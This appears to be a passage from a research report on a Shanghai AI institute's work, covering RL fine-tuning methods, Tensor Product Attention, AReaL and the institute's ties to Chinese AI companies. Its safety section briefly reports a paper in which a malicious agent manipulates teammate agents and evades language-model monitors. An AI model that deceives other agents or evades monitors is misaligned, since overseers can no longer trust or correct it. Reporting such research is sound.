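Llama 2 and Code Llama are long outdated, and the contest scores are now of historical interest. Using tests as rewards has lasted better. According to *Humanline* (2025), the standard practice in mathematical reasoning by 2025 was to train a model on its own newly generated answers, with correctness as the only reward.

A common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a relative of PPO without a value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO calculates the advantage of answer $i$ from the rewards of the whole group:

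$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO was still a baseline for new methods in October 2026, when *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared it with two alternatives on fresh, outdated and fixed data.

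Later comparisons support Xu and colleagues' view that DPO on a fixed dataset is a poor choice, but not their view that DPO itself is the problem. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO on the model's own fresh answers did far better than DPO on fixed data and slightly better than GRPO, both on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks without them. DPO did about as well when the answers came from a version of the model several updates old. The experiments also support the 2024 advice to update the reference model, because without updates, the length of online DPO's answers collapsed on checkable tasks.

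The age of the data therefore seems to matter more than the choice between the two losses, though how much it matters depends on the algorithm. In the *Humanline* experiments, a small model trained with GRPO did significantly worse when it generated its answers only every 64 steps. With a version of GRPO that used different clipping, it scored 59.3% on a mathematics test, the same as when it was trained on fresh answers.

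### Tensor Product Attention

Long answers also take up memory. Each layer of a language model has many "heads", which can pick up different relationships in the text. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. To produce the next token, each head compares the current query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values. The model stores these keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with every token.

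In *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to shrink a language model's key-value cache. Andrew Yao and Yang Yuan co-wrote the paper, and both list the institute as their second affiliation, after Tsinghua.

With $h$ heads of size $d$, the keys of one token form a table of $h$ rows and $d$ columns. Tensor Product Attention (TPA) builds this table from a few pairs of short vectors:

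$$K_t = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r(x_t) \otimes b_r(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the model's internal representation of the token, $a_r$ has $h$ entries and $b_r$ has $d$. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, giving an $h \times d$ table. The number of pairs, $R$, is the rank. TPA treats the values the same way and stores only the short vectors.

With 32 heads of size 128, an ordinary cache holds $2 \times 32 \times 128 = 8{,}192$ numbers per token in each layer. At rank 2, TPA stores two pairs of vectors for the keys and two for the values. Each pair has $32 + 128 = 160$ numbers, so the total is 640, a reduction by a factor of 12.8. In a model with 32 layers and two bytes per number, the cache for 100,000 tokens would shrink from about 52 gigabytes to about 4.

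The drawback is that at rank 2, the keys of all 32 heads are mixtures of only two vectors. But unlike older methods that share keys between heads in a fixed pattern, TPA can change the mixture from token to token.

| Method | Stored numbers per token and layer |
|---|---|
| Standard attention | 8,192 |
| Grouped-query attention, 4 groups of heads | 1,024 |
| TPA, rank 2 | 640 |
| Latent attention, for example 512 + 64 | 576 |
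| Multi-query attention, one key and value for all heads | 256 |

Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed vector for all the heads. It needs extra numbers to mark each token's position, because the usual method, rotating the keys, doesn't combine well with the compression. TPA can rotate the short vectors $b_r$ before storing them. As the table shows, TPA doesn't necessarily use less memory than latent attention, so whether it is the better choice also depends on quality and speed.

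Zhang and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens each. They adjusted the number of heads so that all the methods had the same number of parameters. TPA generally predicted held-out text better than latent attention did, but the differences on standard tests were small. At 353 million parameters, TPA averaged 51.4% and latent attention 50.1%. At 773 million, a simplified version of TPA averaged 53.5%, latent attention 53.3% and full TPA 53.1%. The simplified version had come last at 353 million, so the ranking isn't stable across model sizes.

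In speed tests with up to 524,288 tokens, TPA was clearly faster than the key-sharing methods on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. It matched or slightly beat latent attention on long texts. These tests used rank 1 for keys and values, which makes the cache half the size of the one in the worked example. TPA is a credible alternative at these model sizes, but differences of a few tenths of a point in a 1.5-billion-parameter model don't predict which method would work best in a model a hundred times larger.

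### Category theory and the limits of prompting

Yuan (2022) also used pure mathematics to study language models, asking in *On the Power of Foundation Models* what a perfectly trained model still could not do. He lists the institute as his third affiliation, after Tsinghua and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

In Yuan's category for a language model, the objects are texts, and an arrow, or map, goes from each text to every longer text that begins with it. The arrow represents the model's predictions of what follows the longer text. Other kinds of pretraining produce other arrows, such as the difference between the model's internal representations of two images.

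The Yoneda lemma, a central result of category theory, implies that an object's relationships to all other objects, called arrows, determine the object up to equivalence. Yuan treats a task as a rule that assigns an output to every input and respects the arrows. A prompt is also an object, so a model with fixed weights can only use the relationship between the prompt and the input. He concludes that prompting can solve a task exactly when the task is representable, meaning that some object's relationships match the outputs the task requires.

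If developers train an image model only to detect whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, this guarantees only that the model learns the four rotations. It may also learn to classify what a picture shows, but no prompt is guaranteed to make it do so. Fine-tuning, which Yuan models as training another network on top, has no such limit if data and computing power are sufficient.

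The theorem assumes that the model has learned its pretraining task perfectly and that all relationships are consistent and free of noise. It also gives no practical way to check whether a task such as summarising a contract is representable. For language models, the condition is close to circular: prompting works if some prompt makes the model behave as the task requires.

Yuan hoped that the framework would help researchers choose pretraining tasks, but he wrote that it would not generate better supervised learning algorithms. His later *A Categorical Framework of General Intelligence* (2023) is bolder, concluding that a powerful machine aware of its own state is to be expected "in the near future", although the framework had yet to become a concrete model.

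There is little sign so far that the theory has guided practice. Tsinghua University's page about Yuan and Yao's group lists more applied work, including a framework for evaluating language models on mixtures of code and text and a method for generating mathematical proofs, but the fact that the same people did both isn't evidence that the theorems led to the applied work. TPA, their clearest contribution to model design, is based on ordinary linear algebra.

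### Safety and theoretical guarantees

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao said that safety matters all the more for artificial general intelligence because it lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Nobody can prove that a large language model will never help with a crime in the way that a computer scientist can prove that a sorting algorithm puts every possible list in the right order.

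At the institute, Xu and colleagues have proved theorems about which policies minimise a loss, and Yuan has proved theorems about what an ideal model can represent. These theorems don't establish limits on what a particular trained model will do.

Most of the institute's AI research is about performance, cost or robots. The comparison of DPO and PPO is the closest to safety work because it tests methods that developers use to make models less harmful, and one of its experiments prioritized safety over helpfulness.

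Tsinghua IIIS's *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2025) gives a rough picture of the wider research environment. It covers the first half of 2025 at the department where many of the institute's group leaders work. AI safety is one of seven AI headings and fills two of about 39 pages on AI, or about 5%, with two papers from one group. One paper shows how a malicious agent can manipulate the other agents in a team, for example by exaggerating its own contribution or passing its work on to them, and evade monitors based on language models. The other tests how well language models write test cases for programming problems, which is more relevant to software quality than to safety. The count leaves out relevant work under other headings, such as the Wu group's system for faster RLHF training, and it describes Tsinghua's output, so the institute's own share could be higher or lower.

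## Open-source software and links to China's leading AI companies

To compare PPO with DPO, Xu and colleagues needed software that could run PPO on models with tens of billions of parameters. Yi Wu's group had built its own, ReaLHF, and the ReaLHF paper names the Shanghai institute. Its successor, AReaL, comes from Tsinghua and Ant Group and builds on ReaLHF's framework, but the AReaL paper doesn't name the institute. These two systems are the best-documented route from the institute's research to a large Chinese company.

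### Yi Wu's start-up and ReaLHF

Wu's team founded a start-up, Prosocial Intelligence, in March 2023 to improve language models with reinforcement learning. Ant Group later bought it, according to Pandaily's *AI Startup Prosocial Intelligence Acquired by Ant Group*, and Wu reportedly became chief scientist of Ant's new reinforcement learning laboratory while continuing to teach at Tsinghua. Pandaily's unnamed sources say that Ant paid less than the start-up's peak valuation of $80 million, so early investors lost some of their money, but no more than half.

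KrASIA's interview with Wu, *What will define AI?*, describes Prosocial Intelligence as a company that "later evolved into AReaL". The ReaLHF paper lists OpenPsi as one of Wu's affiliations. OpenPsi is probably the same company, since "Psi" fits the initials of Prosocial Intelligence.

ReaLHF speeds up RLHF. With PPO, RLHF uses four language models: the actor (the model being trained), the critic (its value function), the reward model and the reference model. Each round has six tasks: the actor generates responses, the other three models each process them, and then the actor and the critic are each updated.

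Splitting every job across all the graphics processors (GPUs) makes them spend a lot of time exchanging data. Giving each model its own GPUs reduces this, but some GPUs have to wait because the jobs depend on one another. *ReaL* (Mei, Fu et al., 2024) solves this by moving the models' weights between GPUs during training, so that each job runs on a suitable number of them.

Choosing the arrangement is difficult because, on 64 GPUs, each job has more than 500 options, which gives more than $10^{16}$ plans for all six. ReaLHF takes a few minutes to measure the speed of individual model layers, then uses the results to estimate how long any plan would take. Each estimate takes less than a millisecond, so the program can search through many plans before training starts.

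ReaLHF ran up to 3.58 times as fast as other systems with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its plans outperformed sensible hand-designed ones by 54% on average, which is a better measure of how much the search helps. ReaLHF counts as institute work because four of its six authors, including Wu, list the institute as an affiliation.

### How AReaL works

Models that reason at length before they answer created a new bottleneck in training. A training batch may contain 128 problems with 16 answers each, and a single answer can run to 32,000 tokens. Synchronous training can't update the model until the longest answer is finished. If most answers take 5 minutes and one takes 20, most of the GPUs sit idle for 15 minutes. Adding more GPUs doesn't help much, because each then generates fewer answers at once and spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

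*AReaL* (Fu, Gao et al., 2025) splits the GPUs into two groups. Three quarters of the GPUs generate answers continuously, and the rest update the model whenever enough finished answers have arrived. A separate service checks each answer, for example by running the code in it, and the model trains on each answer only once.

After an update, AReaL interrupts the GPUs that are generating answers and loads the new weights. It discards the KV cache of each unfinished answer, which was computed with the old weights, and recomputes it before the answer continues. Compared with waiting for the answers to finish, this raised generation speed by 12% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 17% for one with 7 billion. A drawback is that several versions of the model may have written parts of the same answer.

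Without a limit, the writers could run far ahead of the trainer and fill the queue with outdated answers. AReaL therefore starts a new answer only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers including the new one, $B$ is the batch size, $i$ is the number of updates so far, and $\eta$ is the maximum age of the data in updates. Suppose $B$ is 100, the model has gone through 10 updates, and $\eta$ is 4. AReaL can then start up to 1,500 answers in total. The trainer has already used 1,000, which leaves at most 500 in progress or waiting. The last of these will go into the fifteenth update, when the model is four versions newer than when the answer began. Setting $\eta = 0$ makes training synchronous again.

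A small $\eta$ keeps the data recent, but a few very long answers can then delay everything else. Fu and colleagues wanted a larger $\eta$, but ordinary PPO works poorly with one. It uses the old policy both to correct for the data having come from a different policy and to centre the band that limits each update. If the old policy is several versions out of date, the band is in the wrong place.

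AReaL uses separate policies for the two purposes. The behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ wrote the token, and the proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the model just before the current training step. The objective becomes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}} \min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

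For example, a token with a positive advantage might have had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote the answer and have a probability of 0.30 now. In ordinary PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the ratio starts at 1.5, which is already above the limit of 1.2, so the model learns nothing from this token. In AReaL, $\rho$ starts at 1, and the probability can rise to 0.36 before the clip takes effect. The factor in front, here 1.5, corrects for the age of the data.

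Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman proposed this split in 2022. Fu and colleagues adapted it to language models and proved that an answer generated by several versions of a model is equivalent to one generated by a single combined policy, so the correction is still valid. They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different age limits and tested it on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

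| Maximum age of data, in updates | Ordinary PPO | Adjusted PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The adjustment clearly helps, but old data still does some harm. The 23.3 result looks like a failed run, since ordinary PPO did much better with even older data. Most of the speedup comes from allowing data to be just one update old, which raised training throughput from about 129,000 tokens per second to 269,000.

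### How much faster is it?

Fu and colleagues report that AReaL is up to 2.77 times faster than a synchronous version of the same system. That synchronous version is slower than verl, another team's open-source synchronous system. Fu and colleagues estimated verl's training hours from its measured speed.

| Model size (parameters) | verl, hours | Synchronous AReaL, hours | AReaL, hours | Speedup over verl |
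|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| 7 billion | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| 14 billion | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.0 |
| 32 billion | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.5 |

Training was about twice as fast for the smaller models, but the advantage shrank for the largest. The trained models were about as accurate as those from synchronous training. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% on a programming test, compared with 61.2% for the synchronous version.

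### Releases and outside use

Ant and Tsinghua released version 1.0 of AReaL in early March 2026. Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *How AReaL v1.0 Enables Scalable Agentic RL on Ascend NPU* dates the release to 2 March, while GMT8 Press' *Ant Group teams up with Tsinghua University to release the stable version* (2026) dates it to 4 March. The main new feature lets developers train existing agents, which are language models that use tools to complete tasks. Developers only need to change the address an agent sends requests to, without rewriting its code.

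Fu and colleagues cite asynchronous systems for games that predate AReaL, as well as earlier language-model systems in which the data could be one or two updates old. GMT8 Press is therefore too generous in calling AReaL the first large-scale system to separate generation from training in this way. AReaL's advance was to make longer delays workable for long answers.

Version 2.0 followed on 2 July 2026, according to NetEase's *Agent的自演进，被刚刚开源的AReaL 2.0按下了加速键* (2026). This version lets an agent learn from its work for real users. Yan, Fu and colleagues argue in *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) that companies need to remove private data from records of that work, test every change against past cases and be able to undo it. But they describe AReaL 2.0 as a prototype that only updates the model's weights, and they leave most of these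 controls for later. Their paper lists Ant, Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, but again not the institute.

People outside the original team use AReaL, though much of the evidence comes from the project itself. According to AReaL's project page, the open-source group CAMEL-AI used it to train SETA, an agent for computer terminals, and an outside contributor worked to make it run on Huawei's Ascend chips. A Huawei developer article supports the claim about Ascend.

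Competing researchers have tried to improve on AReaL. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has each GPU finish its current small batch of answers before loading new weights. This avoids recomputing caches and generating a single answer with several model versions. Ordinary GRPO is enough because the data never gets very old, so AReaL's more complicated objective may be unnecessary when delays are short.

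AReaL's role in Ant's largest models is less clear. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes how Ant trained Ring-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, using a training system called ASystem. Ring-1T is therefore not evidence that AReaL works at that scale.

### GLM, Zhipu and Moonshot AI

The institute's clearest link to a leading family of language models is the 2021 paper that introduced GLM, which predates ReaLHF. Zhilin Yang, who then led language-model research at the institute, co-wrote the paper and listed the institute as his second affiliation, after Tsinghua. None of the other six authors listed the institute.

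At the time, researchers chose between models such as BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and models such as GPT, which writes from left to right. Du, Qian and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches in *GLM*. They removed stretches of text and trained the model to write each missing stretch one token at a time, using the text around the gap. Each token has two position numbers, one for the gap's location in the text and one for the token's place within the gap. Training on short gaps mainly teaches the model to understand text, while training on one long gap at the end teaches it to continue a text much as GPT does.

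GLM did better than BERT, T5 and GPT models of the same size trained on the same data. The best all-round model had 1.25 times as many parameters as BERT Large, or a little over 400 million, which is small by today's standards.

Jie Tang, another co-author of the paper, co-founded Zhipu, which turned GLM into a series of much larger models and the ChatGLM chatbot. The shared name and people make it clear that Zhipu's models descend from the 2021 work, but they don't show how much of its method remains in the current models. One of the paper's seven authors was from the institute.

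Yang, who contributed to GLM, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are a separate family from GLM. He already had expertise in language models before his time at the institute, having co-written the influential papers *Transformer-XL* and *XLNet* in 2019.

Kimi was still a strong model in September 2026. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that can work on programming tasks for more than 10 hours. They chose Kimi K3 as the teacher because it can keep working on a task for a long time. The agent first learned from Kimi K3's successful attempts at programming problems, which often took several hours, and then practised on its own. The choice of Kimi K3 is a practical endorsement, but it doesn't show how Kimi compares with GLM or American models.

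### Robot companies

Three more group leaders have helped found robot companies. Jianyu Chen founded RobotEra, Yang Gao co-founded Spirit AI and Huazhe Xu co-founded Galaxea. The research link is clearest for RobotEra, because Chen listed both the company and the institute as affiliations on the 2024 paper about robots that learn from a video-generating model. The paper is evidence of joint research, but it doesn't show that RobotEra's products use the method.

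These founders knew one another before the institute existed, and it gave them another place to work together. KrASIA reports that Wu, Chen, Gao and Xu are known as the "Berkeley Four". Wu joined Tsinghua in October 2018, more than a year before the institute opened, and encouraged the others to return to China too.

The institute's members are taking different approaches to robot learning. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Wu described a layered system. The lower layers handle quick reactions, such as gripping a cup, and need little human knowledge. Wu wants to use large language models in the upper layers because planning tasks that last for hours requires a lot of human knowledge.

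Many robot companies instead focus on vision-language-action models, which learn from huge amounts of robot data to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Wu told KrASIA that these models are too small to become fully capable agents, and that he would rather perfect digital agents first and combine them with robots later. Chen's work starts from the physical side, using recordings of people as well as robots.

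Wu is probably right that a robot needs a capable planner to clean a house, but a good plan is of little use if the movements fail. Chen's robot hand succeeded in 75% of familiar tasks. If each step of a ten-step chore had that success rate and failures were independent, the robot would complete the chore only about 6% of the time. Better planning could help it notice mistakes and try again, but the case for working on basic movements first is strong. Wu himself acknowledges that software tools usually work as an agent intends, whereas opening a door or grabbing a bag still often goes wrong.

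### The institute's place in Shanghai

Shanghai has other AI institutes with different roles. Shanghai AI Laboratory, also founded in 2020, is much larger and develops and releases its own large models under the name Intern. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, which opened in 2024, concentrates on training doctoral students together with universities. The Qi Zhi Institute is closer to a collection of professors' research groups, and it typically produces papers and software credited to several institutions.

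The institute does not appear to have trained a large general-purpose model of its own. The biggest model in the Tensor Product Attention study had 1.5 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues started from models that Meta had already trained. GLM was a shared project in which the institute had little recorded involvement.

Computing power is one likely reason for researchers who want to work at large scale to join a company. The 2021 study of PPO in team games needed only a single desktop GPU. For AReaL, Fu and colleagues had a cluster of 512 GPUs, and according to the project page, Ant's supercomputing team helped them run large clusters.

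### A source of methods or a second affiliation?

The institute can be seen as a source of people and methods for companies, and ReaLHF is the best evidence for this view. Fu and colleagues state that they built AReaL on ReaLHF, and the project page also credits it, so Ant now maintains software that is partly based on institute research. The city's science commission also credits the institute with incubating three companies, which shows that officials see this as part of its job.

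It is also possible that the institute serves mainly as a second affiliation for Tsinghua staff. Most of the group leaders' papers list Tsinghua first. When Wu's work moved to Ant, the papers stopped naming the institute but still named Tsinghua. Tsinghua IIIS also reports AReaL among the results of Wu's group. Wu and Yang were both well into their careers before they came to Shanghai.

The evidence fits this second view better for most of the company links. ReaLHF is the main exception, but its paper also names OpenPsi, Wu's company, so it is hard to say how much the institute contributed. Both views can be true, since a part-time post can still give a researcher students, money and time for a risky project.

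Shared authorship shows that people worked on the same paper, but not who had the idea or who paid for the computers. A career move is weaker evidence, because researchers bring skills from every earlier job and a company may hire someone for work done long before. Reused code is stronger evidence because anyone can compare the two programs, although the company might have built something similar anyway. Budgets, computing records and a list of staff who worked only in Shanghai would be better evidence of the institute's own influence than another list of successful founders.
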